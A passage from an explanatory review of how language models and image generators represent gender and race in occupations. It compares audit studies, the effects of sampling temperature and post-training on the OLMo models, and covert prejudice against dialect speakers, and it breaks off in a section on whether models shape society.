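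They also concluded that the models exaggerate beyond both baselines, at least for women. With "she", the models chose men's jobs less often and women's jobs more often than the baselines would predict. This conclusion is stronger for women's jobs than for men's. Suppose that 90% of nurses and 45% of doctors are women, and that a nurse and a doctor are equally likely to be late. Then "she" is the nurse with a probability of 90 / (90 + 45), or 67%, and the doctor with a probability of 33%. A model that chose in exactly these proportions would pick each job less often than its share of women would predict. So the comparison may partly explain why the models chose men's jobs too rarely, but it can't explain why they chose women's jobs too often, and that exaggeration seems real.

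However, a person who had to give one answer would also be right most often by saying "the nurse" every time. Always giving the more likely answer is sensible when guessing, but the resulting answers misrepresent the proportions in the population.

In response to the objection that models simply reflect society, Kotek and colleagues argue that even an accurate description of the present adds to the bias. Their reason is that few women work in some professions because barriers once kept them out. This argument concerns values and effects on readers, and it would apply equally to a model that did not exaggerate at all.

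### Stories from ten models

Later audits let models write freely, since most people don't use chatbots to work out pronouns. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), Chen, Zhan and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several small open models, write the opening of a story about a main character with a given occupation. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations. The researchers inferred the character's gender from the name, which was accurate for 98.8% of the 3,000 stories they checked by hand.

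All ten models overrepresented women in their stories. Women typically made up between 65% and more than 80% of a model's main characters. Across the ten models, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. The models often made most lawyers and emergency medical workers women, although these jobs are gender-neutral or lean slightly male.

The models still ranked the occupations in a conventional order, and every model's order was closer to people's ratings than to US labour statistics. For Gemma 2 27B, tau was 0.72 with the ratings and 0.62 with the statistics. Ignoring ties, this means that 86% of all pairs of occupations were in the same order as in the ratings, and 81% were in the same order as in the statistics. For GPT-4o, the two percentages were much closer, at about 78% and 77%.

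Chen and colleagues conclude that the models match people's perceptions of occupations more closely than the real workforce. Their result agrees with that of Kotek and colleagues, but both studies measured perceptions with ratings from the same 2003 paper by Kennison and Trofe. Chen and colleagues' labour statistics are from 2023. If some occupations changed in those 20 years, a model with outdated information could match the old ratings better without having learned stereotypes. Comparing the models with labour statistics from 2003 would help to separate the two explanations.

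The official statistics are also coarser than the raters' judgments. For example, they put writers and authors in one category, while the raters judged them separately. The statistics therefore can't be used to rank one above the other, which probably lowers their agreement with the models a little.

### How a model can have both faults

Too many women and exaggerated stereotypes sound like opposite faults, but one model can easily have both, because shift and slope are separate quantities. The odds of a woman, meaning the number of women for every man, give a simple S-shaped version:

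odds in the output = k × (real odds)^s

A k above 1 shifts every occupation toward women, and an s above 1 makes the slope steeper, widening the differences between occupations. The table shows rounded results for five invented occupations.

| Real share of women | More women (k = 3, s = 1) | Exaggeration (k = 1, s = 2) | Both (k = 3, s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1% | 4% |
| 30% | 56% | 16% | 36% |
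| 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 88% | 84% | 94% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

In the last column, women make up 62% of workers on average instead of 50%, yet the most male occupation is even more male. Whether the model seems to favour women or exclude them therefore depends on whether one looks at the average or at jobs such as carpenter and mechanic. Gadhia and colleagues found this pattern in OLMo 3, which overrepresented women in all but the most male-dominated jobs.

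The occupations are in the same order in every column, so the rankings Chen and colleagues report can't show whether the models exaggerated the differences between occupations.

### A million and a half invented workers

Van der Linden and colleagues measured how far models' profiles of US workers differed from US labour statistics for 2023. They had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium generate profiles of workers in 41 occupations, giving each worker a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. Each model wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, except DeepSeek, which wrote 1,000. The researchers didn't mention balance in the prompt and left the models' settings at their defaults.

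Within an occupation, the models produced very little variety. In the typical occupation, every profile from DeepSeek and Mistral had the same gender, as did 99% of GPT-4's and 89% of Gemini's. The study also measures variety by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of women. H is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 if the split is even. Real occupations averaged 0.66, the value for an occupation that is 83% one sex and 17% the other. GPT-4 averaged 0.30, the value for a 95–5 split, and Mistral 0.15, which corresponds to about 98–2. Gemini had the most variety at 0.45, or about 91–9.

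In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, the gender majority in the profiles was the opposite of the real one. Twenty of these reversals turned a mostly male occupation into a mostly female one, and seven went the other way. Women made up 59% to 100% of the chef profiles, although most real chefs are men. Three of the four models also made most doctors and most chemists women. Gemini had ten of the reversals. It made 78% of engineers women, compared with 15% in reality, and 85% of software developers, compared with 20%.

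In the other 137 combinations, the models kept the real majority and usually enlarged it. They made truck drivers, electricians and construction workers even more male than in reality, and nurses and childcare workers even more female. The fitted curves are steep near the median occupation, where the paper's regression coefficients imply that one more percentage point in the real share of women goes with about 3.7 more points in GPT-4's output and about 1.4 more in Gemini's.

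The paper describes the exaggeration for women as small, with a slope only 0.17 above that of a perfect match. That figure probably describes the whole curve. Real occupations range from almost no women to almost all women, so across the full range, the share of women in a model's output can't rise much faster than the real share. A model has much more room to exaggerate in the middle of the range.

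The models' profiles exaggerated how segregated the workforce is but understated the gender pay gap within occupations. Among occupations with usable pay data, men typically earn about $7,600 a year more than women in the same job. Three of the four models typically gave women and men identical salaries, and Gemini's typical gap was $750.

### Why the pooled result has the opposite sign

Van der Linden and colleagues report a confusing result for gender. At the median occupation, where about 36% of workers are women, GPT-4 overrepresents women by 10.7 percentage points, DeepSeek by 9.1 and Mistral by 6.9, while Gemini underrepresents them by 7.6. These errors average to an overrepresentation of about 5 points, but when the researchers combined the profiles from all four models, the share of women was 6.1 points too low.

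This is possible because the pooled figure comes from a separate curve fitted to the combined data and read at one point, not from averaging the other four figures. The paper doesn't explain the change of sign, but its use of robust regression for the main results suggests a likely reason. This method gives less weight to occupations that would otherwise pull strongly on the curve. Gemini's engineers and software developers are far from where a smooth curve would put them. If the method largely disregards such occupations, the curve falls, even though they contain many of the extra women.

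The ordinary regressions in the paper's appendix fit this explanation. For the median occupation, they estimate the share of women at about 37% in Gemini's outputs and about 46% in the other three models' outputs, all above the real share of 36%. But with only 41 occupations, the margins of error are between about 11 and 17 points, so no model clearly differs from the real share.

The pooled figure therefore isn't good evidence that these models underrepresent women. Women were modestly overrepresented on average across the occupations, and most of the reversals favoured them. The size of the shift depends on how much weight the unusual occupations get, and for Gemini so does its direction.

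### Race

The differences for race were larger. On average across occupations and models, the outputs underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9. They overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

Part of the gap for White workers comes from how workers are labeled. US statistics treat Hispanic ethnicity as separate from race, so the same person can count as both Hispanic and White, and the official shares add up to more than 100%. The models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their workers. In a group of 100 workers where 70 are White and not Hispanic, 20 are both White and Hispanic, and 10 are Black, the official share of White workers would be 90%. If a model reproduced this group exactly but labeled the 20 only as "Hispanic", the White share in its output would be 70%.

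The four average differences add up to −11 points, which should be roughly the size of this effect. That would leave a gap of about 20 points for White workers that the labels don't explain. The labels also don't explain Mistral's profiles of biologists, in which the White share was 84 points too low and the Asian share 87 points too high.

For Black workers, the shift is small in percentage points but large in proportion. At the median occupation, about 11% of workers are Black, but the fitted share was below 1% for all four models. Black workers appeared in larger numbers in only a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles. Because the models show almost no Black workers in most jobs, the share varies little between jobs, and the regression slope is below 1. Such a slope would normally mean that a model weakens stereotypes, but it does not mean that here.

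By contrast, all four models made almost all workers Hispanic in one stereotyped job, housekeeping. They overstated the Hispanic share by about 48 percentage points, and Gemini's reached 99.9%. Gemini was also the only model whose overall racial variety was close to that of the real workforce, with an average entropy of 1.26 compared with 1.32. Yet its proportions were still wrong, and at the median occupation it underrepresented White workers more than the other three models did.

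Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the similarities between models from three countries come from shared influences such as common training data. But they tested only one prompt, so some of the similarity could come from its wording.

### Films, pictures and opinions

The finding that models overrepresent women doesn't hold for everything they write. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does each of 12 occupations and 10 domestic tasks. They then asked the models the same questions and had them create films, podcasts, videos and other media about a person in each role.

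The direct answers were fairly accurate. For the five general-purpose models, the average correlation with people's answers was 0.81. Men were much more common in the media. When the researchers converted everything to percentages, men made up about 44% in the direct answers and 66% in the media. For cooking, the shares were 16% and 79%. The conversion is rough, because it assumes, for example, that "most often men" means 75%, but the difference was clearly in the same direction for six of the eight models.

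Kazemi and colleagues point out that men hold about 75% of the roles in film and television. A model that had learned how scripts are usually written would therefore produce too many men, matching films but misrepresenting who cooks in real life. The shift also varied by language. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba than in English with an Indian or Nigerian character, so an audit in English alone would have missed most of it. There was no effect in Hausa.

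The comparison with the United States is weak because only 30 of the people surveyed lived there. The Indian survey matched official statistics well only for formal jobs such as doctor and engineer. Official surveys tend to miss women's informal work, so the Indian survey may be the better baseline for informal jobs.

An instruction to match the country's actual demographics did not reliably improve accuracy. An instruction to include balanced representation lowered the correlation between GPT-5.1's media and the survey from 0.45 to −0.22, so roles people see as female tended to go to men, and vice versa.

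Image generators also overrepresent men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found that women were underrepresented in nearly every occupation, with exceptions for mechanics and pilots in some generators. Between 97% and 100% of the pictures of programmers showed men, depending on the generator. In US statistics, about 15% of engineers are women, compared with 3% or 4% in these pictures and 78% in Gemini's profiles.

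The exaggeration extends beyond jobs to the link between people's politics and their other opinions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared real survey answers with those of models playing people with particular characteristics. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but between 60% and 69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. Real conservatives and liberals disagreed with members of their own group far more than the simulated ones did.

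### Why the audits disagree

The table compares five of the audits. All of the language models in it have since been superseded by newer ones.

| Audit | Newest models | What the models produced | Baseline | Result for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | GPT-2 | A job for a given sex | US statistics, 2019 | Close, with differences between jobs slightly flattened |
| Kotek and colleagues | Four models from 2023 | A choice between two jobs | Ratings from 2003, US statistics | Too concentrated in women's jobs |
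| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | A main character with a name | Ratings from 2003, US statistics for 2023 | Too many |
| Van der Linden and colleagues | Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 | A profile with a stated gender | US statistics, 2023 | Too many on average, with differences between jobs exaggerated |
| Kazemi and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Films, podcasts and other media | A survey of beliefs | Too few |

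The task can change the result even for closely related models. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL, the largest version of the model in the first row, and men were the main characters in 82% of its stories. This is compatible with the good match that Kirk and colleagues found, because their prompts said whether the worker was a woman or a man and GPT-2 filled in the job, whereas the story prompt gave the job and left the character's gender open. GPT-2 could have linked women to roughly the right jobs and still have written mostly about men.

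Forcing a model to choose one answer adds its own exaggeration, as with the doctor and the nurse. The models that Kotek and colleagues tested gave the same answer three times out of three in 90% of cases. Sampling free writing many times should reveal the full range, but the near-uniform profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral suggest that these models behave as if they had to make one choice there too. Asking directly about proportions avoids this problem, which may be one reason the models did so much better on such questions in the four-country study.

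The result also depends on whether the baseline is people's beliefs or labour statistics. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues used, the average occupation is about 5 points more male than in the labour statistics. Each of the ten models therefore overrepresents women by about 5 points more when the same outputs are compared with the ratings instead of the statistics.

Some audits use neither. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), which covers 12 models including GPT-5, measures the difference between the sexes. It takes the percentage of a model's women and the percentage of its men in each occupation and adds up the differences:

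gap = sum over occupations of |share of women in the job − share of men in the job|

A gap of zero means that a model gives women and men the same mix of jobs. Zero is the right target for someone who wants a model to treat the sexes alike, but a model that copied the real workforce perfectly would have a gap well above zero. The measure can show that models differ from one another and that gendered patterns persist, but not whether models reflect society's biases or amplify them.

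The baseline year matters most for occupations near an even split. About 46% of US doctors were women in 2023, so a model that portrays nearly all doctors as women reverses the real majority. If women become 51% of doctors, the same output will exaggerate the majority instead.

Post-training is another possible cause of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues think it explains why GPT-2 XL wrote mostly about men while the newer models wrote mostly about women, since developers train newer models to be helpful and to avoid offence. But the newer models are also larger and were trained on different text. Gadhia and colleagues found that the base model of OLMo 3 already overrepresented women in nearly all of the 84 occupations they checked, so post-training can't be the only cause in that model.

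Finally, a recent audit may be about an old model. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) analysed 360 stories from GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. Women were the main characters in 172 of them, close to half. The split also varied with the country from which the researchers used the model. Six of the ten civil engineers in stories generated in Germany were women, compared with none of the ten in India. Ten stories are too few to establish much about either country, and GPT-3.5's results may not hold for its successors. Results for GPT-5.1, the newest language model in the table, may not hold for later models either, because the overrepresented sex changed between GPT-2 XL and GPT-4o.

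## Where between the training text and the answer does distortion arise?

Audits of finished models can't show where a skew came from. If a model portrays too many engineers as men, its training text may have done the same. The model may also have exaggerated a skew in the text while learning from it, or the skew may have entered later, through post-training or the rule that picks each word. To tell these causes apart, researchers need the training text and a copy of the model from each stage of training. Companies rarely release either, so the most direct evidence comes from OLMo, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

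### What prediction training rewards

During pretraining, a model works through real text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The lower the probability it gave to the word that came next, the larger its penalty. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) describes the goal as approximating the distribution of human text as accurately as possible.

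Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence about a doctor, writers continue with "he" 70% of the time and with "she" 30% of the time. If the model gives "he" a probability of q and "she" the rest, its average penalty is

penalty = −0.7 × ln q − 0.3 × ln (1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7. It rises to 0.69 if the model treats the two words as equally likely, and to 0.76 if it gives "he" 90%. Prediction training therefore pushes a base model towards the proportions in its corpus and discourages both exaggerating a skew and removing it.

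Distortion can still arise because few of the sentences people type into a model appear word for word in its corpus, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Resnik explains that it can connect two words that never occur together, as long as both occur with some third word. If a corpus rarely mentions the sex of glaziers, a model may treat them like carpenters and plumbers, and could then portray them as male more or less often than the corpus does when it mentions their sex.

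A model that has learned its corpus accurately can still give an answer that differs from the corpus average, because it responds to clues about date and setting.

### An early measurement with pictures

Researchers first measured this kind of exaggeration in programs that label pictures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a program that names the activity in a photograph and says who is doing it. (The lead author is not the Zhao of *Set the Clock*.) For each of 212 activities, they calculated

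share of men = pictures with a man / (pictures with a man + pictures with a woman)

In the training pictures, 33% of the people cooking were men. When the trained program labelled new pictures, which the researchers assumed had the same proportions, it labelled only 16% of the cooks as men. The share of men among people serving fell from 40% to 12%. On average, the program exaggerated an activity's existing skew towards one sex by 5 percentage points, and by 7 points where one sex made up more than 70%. It exaggerated the skew in only about 46% of the activities. A second program, which recognised objects such as kitchen tools, exaggerated the skew by 3.6 points.

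The likely cause is that the program must give one answer, as with the doctor and the nurse in Kotek and colleagues' test. If the cook's face is hidden, "woman" is always the safer guess. A program that recognised the cook's sex in half the pictures and guessed "woman" in the rest would label about 16.5% of cooks as men, which is very close to the real result.

Zhao and colleagues then changed how the program chose its labels, so that the share of men in each activity had to stay close to the share in the training pictures. This cut the average exaggeration by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. The training pictures were as lopsided as before, and the correction only made the program match them more closely, which someone who holds the mirroring view should want.

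### How the choice of words adds to a skew

A language model faces a similar choice at every word. It produces probabilities, and a separate rule turns them into text. The most common rule uses a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probabilities before the system draws a word at random. With only two candidates,

new share of "he" = p(he)^(1/T) / (p(he)^(1/T) + p(she)^(1/T))

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a lower temperature makes the more likely word even more likely. The table shows how often the system would write "he".

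| Model's probability of "he" | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 69% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

A model that had learned its corpus perfectly would thus exaggerate the corpus's imbalances at any temperature below 1. Lowering the temperature has the same effect on the odds as steepening the slope. A temperature of T raises the odds of "he" to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them, while words that are equally likely stay equally likely.

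Some systems also discard unlikely words. A common method keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least 90% and drops the rest. If "he" has a probability of 70% and "she" 30%, the system can choose either, but if "he" is at 92%, it never chooses "she".

The effect of temperature depends on the model's existing skew. Gadhia and colleagues had OLMo 3 write stories at four temperatures between 0.2 and 1. Female characters became less likely as the temperature rose, and their estimated odds were roughly two and a half times as high at 0.2 as at 1. That would fit a model that makes most of its characters women, because a low temperature makes the more common sex even more common.

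*How far can bias go?* tried four such settings on the older OLMo 7B and found that they made little practical difference. In its regressions, the settings and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. This doesn't rule out a shift of several points, because occupations differ so much that such a shift would account for little of the total variation.

### From the corpus to the base model

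The same study provides the most direct comparison between a corpus and the model trained on it. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers took 100,000 documents from the Dolma corpus and counted words such as "she" and "father" in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. They then had OLMo 7B and two tuned versions of it complete 23 openings, such as "On a typical day, the carpenter", which produced more than three million responses. They kept a response only if all its gendered words pointed to the same sex.

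Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women's share in the text was also below the official US figures for most occupations. Much of the skew was therefore in the text before training began.

The base model reproduced the corpus's gender imbalance and slightly exaggerated it. On average, women's share was 8.5 percentage points lower in the output than in the corpus. It fell by 15.7 points in farming, fishing and forestry and by 14.1 in installation and repair, and rose only in cleaning, by 2.7. The average distance from an even split grew from 25 points in the corpus to 35 in the output.

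The paper's formula for amplification needs some care:

amplification = average over occupations of (women's share in the output − women's share in the text)

A positive result means that the model's output includes more women than the training text, whether that strengthens or weakens stereotypes. The formula therefore counts the base model's −8.5 as "de-amplification", even though the paper rightly concludes that the model made women's under-representation worse. Zhao and colleagues' measure instead tracks the share of whichever sex was already in the majority. Two invented occupations show how much the measures can differ.

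| Women in the text | Women in the output | *How far can bias go?* | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | −10 | +10 |
| 80% | 90% | +10 | +10 |
| Average | | 0 | +10 |

Both occupations become more segregated, but the first measure averages to zero because it detects a shift towards one sex and can miss a steeper slope. This limitation matters less for OLMo 7B's base model, since nearly all the occupations leaned male in the text and a shift towards men exaggerated the imbalance in most of them.

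Some of the 8.5 points may come from how the study counted mentions. It counted "She called the plumber" as a female mention of a plumber, although the sentence doesn't indicate the plumber's sex. Such sentences probably make the text look more balanced than its actual descriptions of plumbers, so a model that reproduced those descriptions exactly would seem to exaggerate the skew. The finding that the base model stays close to its corpus is therefore more secure than the finding that it adds to the skew.

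### What post-training changes

Post-training had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. After OLMo 7B had learned from example answers, women's share was on average 10.5 points higher than in the corpus. After further training on preferences, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, the gap was 27.1 points, and women were overrepresented in most occupations compared with the real workforce.

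The stereotyped pattern remained in the version with preference training. Women's share rose by about 51 points in architecture and engineering and 52 in the sciences, but by 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair. The average distance from an even split had dropped to 21 points after training on example answers, then rose to 25. Women's share increased in nearly every occupation, which brought some closer to an even split and pushed others past it.

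Gadhia and colleagues studied OLMo 3 as a base model, after training on example answers, after further training on preferences, and after final training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. They collected 19,200 stories about people in 15 occupations. The prompt stated the person's sex for half of the stories and left it to the model for the rest. The odds below come from the stories in which the model chose.

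| Stage | OLMo 7B: women's share compared with the corpus | OLMo 3 7B: odds of a female character compared with its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −8.5 points | 1 |
| Example answers | +10.5 points | 2.31 times |
| Preferences | +27.1 points | 2.77 times |
| Checkable tasks | Not part of its training | 3.14 times |

When the odds of a female character rise to 3.14 times the base model's, the change in the share of women depends on the starting share. If the base model made half the characters in an occupation women, the final model would make about 76% of them women. If it made 2% of them women, the share would rise only to about 6%, which is why carpenters could remain almost all male. Occupation still affected a character's gender far more than the stage of training did. By the study's estimates, the odds of a female character were more than a thousand times as high for a secretary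 as for a carpenter.

Most of the increase came with the example answers. The margins of error for the three stages overlap (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62), so the steady rise from stage to stage is less certain than the overall increase.

Gadhia and colleagues counted about 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male ones in the roughly 2.1 million example answers, a female surplus of 7.7%. Mentions of occupations in the same data leaned male. Neither imbalance comes close to accounting for the odds more than doubling. A count over the whole data set may be too crude, because a model asked for a story could draw mainly on the stories among the examples, and those might have a different balance.

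In both studies, the prompts also changed between the base model and the first tuned version. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them a text to continue and gave the tuned models a request. The new wording could explain part of the jump between these two stages. The prompts stayed the same across later stages, so comparisons between those don't have this problem.

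Preference training can overshoot the data for a different reason. The preferred answers used for OLMo 7B still leaned male, but less than the rejected ones, with average imbalances of 12.8% and 20.4%. A model that simply copied the preferred answers would lean male too. But preference training rewards the difference between better and worse answers, and has no target proportion at which to stop. What holds it back is a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. In an idealised version, if stories about women earn an extra reward r, then

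new odds of a woman = old odds × exp(r / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model back. A small but consistent preference multiplies the odds by the same number in every occupation. The result is a general shift towards women with the old ranking of occupations intact, roughly what both studies found. Neither study tested this explanation, though, and it doesn't cover the jump after the example answers in OLMo 3.

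Post-training also changed what the stories contained. When the prompt stated the person's sex, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied than those about men. After each later stage, the stories about men were more varied, by about half a standard deviation. Someone who only counted female characters would conclude that women had gained from post-training and would miss this change.

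Pretraining doesn't always lead a model to underrepresent women. OLMo 7B's output contained fewer women than its corpus, but OLMo 3's base model already overrepresented women compared with the real workforce. Gadhia and colleagues didn't count women and men in OLMo 3's pretraining corpus, so the model may have matched its corpus or departed from it. They also prompted the model to fill in missing details such as name and gender, which could have affected the genders it chose.

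### Prejudice beneath polite answers

Post-training may also hide a prejudice without reducing it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this with African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with versions in standard American English that had the same meaning. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", where the standard version has "I am so happy". They placed each text in prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities that 12 models gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". They repeated the test with unpaired tweets.

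The models linked the dialect with adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". Since 1933, psychologists have repeatedly asked Americans to choose adjectives for ethnic groups, and the models' associations were more negative than the answers about African Americans in any of these surveys. But when the prompt named African Americans, most of the models gave more positive adjectives than people had in any of the surveys.

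The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Real courts don't decide cases this way, but the differences can only come from the texts.

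Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further with people's ratings, to see what human feedback changes. When prompts named African Americans explicitly, the favorability of the adjectives the models chose rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For speakers of African American English, it stayed at about −1.1, with no detectable change. The comparison covers only one pair of models and could have missed a modest improvement for dialect speakers, but the contrast is large.

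Hofmann and colleagues argue that the prejudice comes from web text, which includes parodies of the dialect. Developers filter out open racism and raters mark it down, but common feedback data contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports earlier findings that text in the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training sets, partly because filters remove it. It also reports that reward models, which stand in for human raters during post-training, often score standard English higher. Post-training could therefore add to the prejudice as well as conceal it.

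The models' associations matched the 1933 survey best and the 2012 survey worst. This looks like a lag of several generations, but the models could instead be reflecting prejudice that people have today and don't admit to. The surveys asked people openly, while the models responded to a dialect, and someone who would never tick "lazy" on a questionnaire may still judge a speaker by his grammar. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners found a Black speaker's alibi less trustworthy when he used the dialect. Having present-day readers rate the same tweets would help decide between the two explanations.

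Newer tests find the same prejudice but disagree about its size. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on adjectives that matter for housing, such as "reliable" and "messy". For each adjective, they calculated

score = log p(adjective | dialect) − log p(adjective | standard English)

Negative adjectives had an average score of 0.154 for African American English, which makes them about 17% more likely. All ten models leaned in this direction when the prompt was about choosing a roommate. But the effect was only modestly larger than the differences the method produced for trivial contrasts, such as between people who like red and people who like blue. Some opposites, including "dirty" and "clean", also both became more likely, which doesn't look like a coherent stereotype.

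Abdullah and Orji found that their models judged most harshly the dialects they predicted worst, and suggest that gaps in the training text contribute to the prejudice. The evidence is weak because they compared only four varieties of English. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers, which is evidence against unfamiliarity being the main cause.

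In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had three newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, rate tweets from the same collection for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models again rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap widened when the models saw both versions at once, as they might when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect increased the bias further. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), which tested models including GPT-5 Mini, also found more bias when the prompt named the dialect.

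Hofmann and colleagues found that models are polite when the prompt names a racial group. The newer studies named a way of speaking instead, which may be why their results seem to contradict that finding. Developers have worked hard on how models talk about race and may have paid much less attention to dialects. If so, post-training improved the answers it targeted and left closely related ones unchanged.

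### Can training remove such biases?

Resnik draws the much stronger conclusion that harmful biases are unavoidable in language models as developers now conceive them. He argues that this is because these models are designed to absorb the patterns in human text. His objection isn't about amplification, since a model that copied its corpus perfectly would amplify nothing and still have every bias that worries him.

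Resnik illustrates the argument with three statements about nurses in the United States: they work in healthcare, they usually wear blue on the job, and they tend to choose a dress for formal events. Only the first is part of what "nurse" means. The second happens to be true, and relying on it harms nobody. The third also happens to be true, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. He argues that all three are the same kind of pattern to a model that learns only from how words occur together, and that prediction training rewards the model for learning each of them.

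Resnik doubts that human feedback can repair the biases a model learns from its training text. A small group of raters, following the developer's instructions, replaces the biases of many writers with its own. Norms also change, sometimes within weeks. And developers limit how far feedback can move a model from its pretrained state, because a model that moves too far may produce gibberish that still earns high rewards. Resnik cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to write malicious code and the models began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Nobody can see what else a correction has changed, so a bias that disappears in one place may turn up in another.

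Resnik acknowledges that he has no formal proof and that the conclusion could change if developers trained models on carefully selected text or on more than text.

The best reply is that human writing contains the distinctions he thinks models can't learn. Male nurses appear in it regularly, while nurses with no connection to healthcare hardly ever do, so a model can learn that nurses almost always work in healthcare but aren't always women. Women doctors write about patients who took them for the nurse, but few people complain that somebody expected a nurse to wear blue. To predict such complaints well, a model has to learn which assumptions people resent. Post-training would then only need to make the model act on a distinction it had already learned.

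Resnik accepts that models can describe the distinction when asked, but says this is no evidence about how they process other requests. The dialect results support him, since the same models openly praised African Americans but rated speakers of African American English lower. Being able to describe the distinction makes it plausible that a model could learn it, but doesn't show that present models apply it reliably.

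In Touileb and colleagues' example of Norwegian nurses, the harm comes from using a fact about the workforce to judge a particular person. Developers might prevent that use without deleting the knowledge. Kondapally and colleagues tried something close to this by training Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same score, using its own scores for the standard English version as the target. The gap shrank for several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, so training can reduce hidden prejudice if developers aim at it directly. The improvement was inconsistent when the model saw the two versions side by side.

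## Do models change the society they are said to mirror?

The view that models should mirror society makes sense only if models don't also change society. Suppose 60% of writers use "firefighter" rather than "fireman", while a model uses it 40% of the time, an error of 20 points. If the model's readers pick up the older word until only 50% of writers use "firefighter", the error falls to 10 points. The model has become more accurate because it changed how people write, although nobody has improved it.

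Text written by models also makes current usage harder to define. Grieve and colleagues treat a variety of language as a population of texts. If a chatbot drafts a letter and a person signs it, someone has to decide whether the letter belongs to that population. If it does, the usage that a new model should match comes partly from older models.

Models could influence society by two routes. The first is through readers, because a model can repeat a bias to far more people than expressed it. If 1,000 people wrote down a stereotype and a model repeats it in one of every 1,000 answers, it will appear in a million of every billion answers. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* argues that even a small bias can matter when models spread it through billions of daily interactions. This argument about scale still needs evidence that the answers change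 readers at all.

The second route is through training data. People post model-written text online, and developers collect it and train new models on it. This can happen even if no reader changes their mind. Either route could lead to value-lock.

### Mirror or mould?

Advertising researchers have argued about the same question for decades. Pollay (1986), in *The Distorted Mirror*, argued that advertising reflects only some of a society's values and strengthens the ones it reflects. Holbrook (1987), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, What's Unfair in the Reflections on Advertising?*, defended advertising as largely a mirror of values its audiences already hold.

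*A meta-analysis of gender roles in advertising* (Eisend, 2010) tested the two positions by pooling 64 studies of television and radio advertisements. Stereotyping was common but had declined over the years. Eisend compared stereotyping with changes in gender equality and related values, and found that advertising followed society rather than the other way round. This is the best precedent for the mirroring view, because critics had long accused this powerful commercial medium of moulding gender roles, and it seems mostly to have followed them.

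The precedent may not carry over to language models. Advertisers lose money when they annoy their customers, and they make new advertisements all the time, so they have a reason and an opportunity to keep up with changing attitudes. A model keeps using what it learned from old text until someone retrains it. People also recognise an advertisement as an attempt to persuade them, whereas a chatbot's suggestion can end up in a sentence they think of as their own. And a comparison of broad trends can't rule out that advertisements affect individual viewers or slow a change that happens anyway. Experiments on people can test influence more directly.

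### Learning from a biased program

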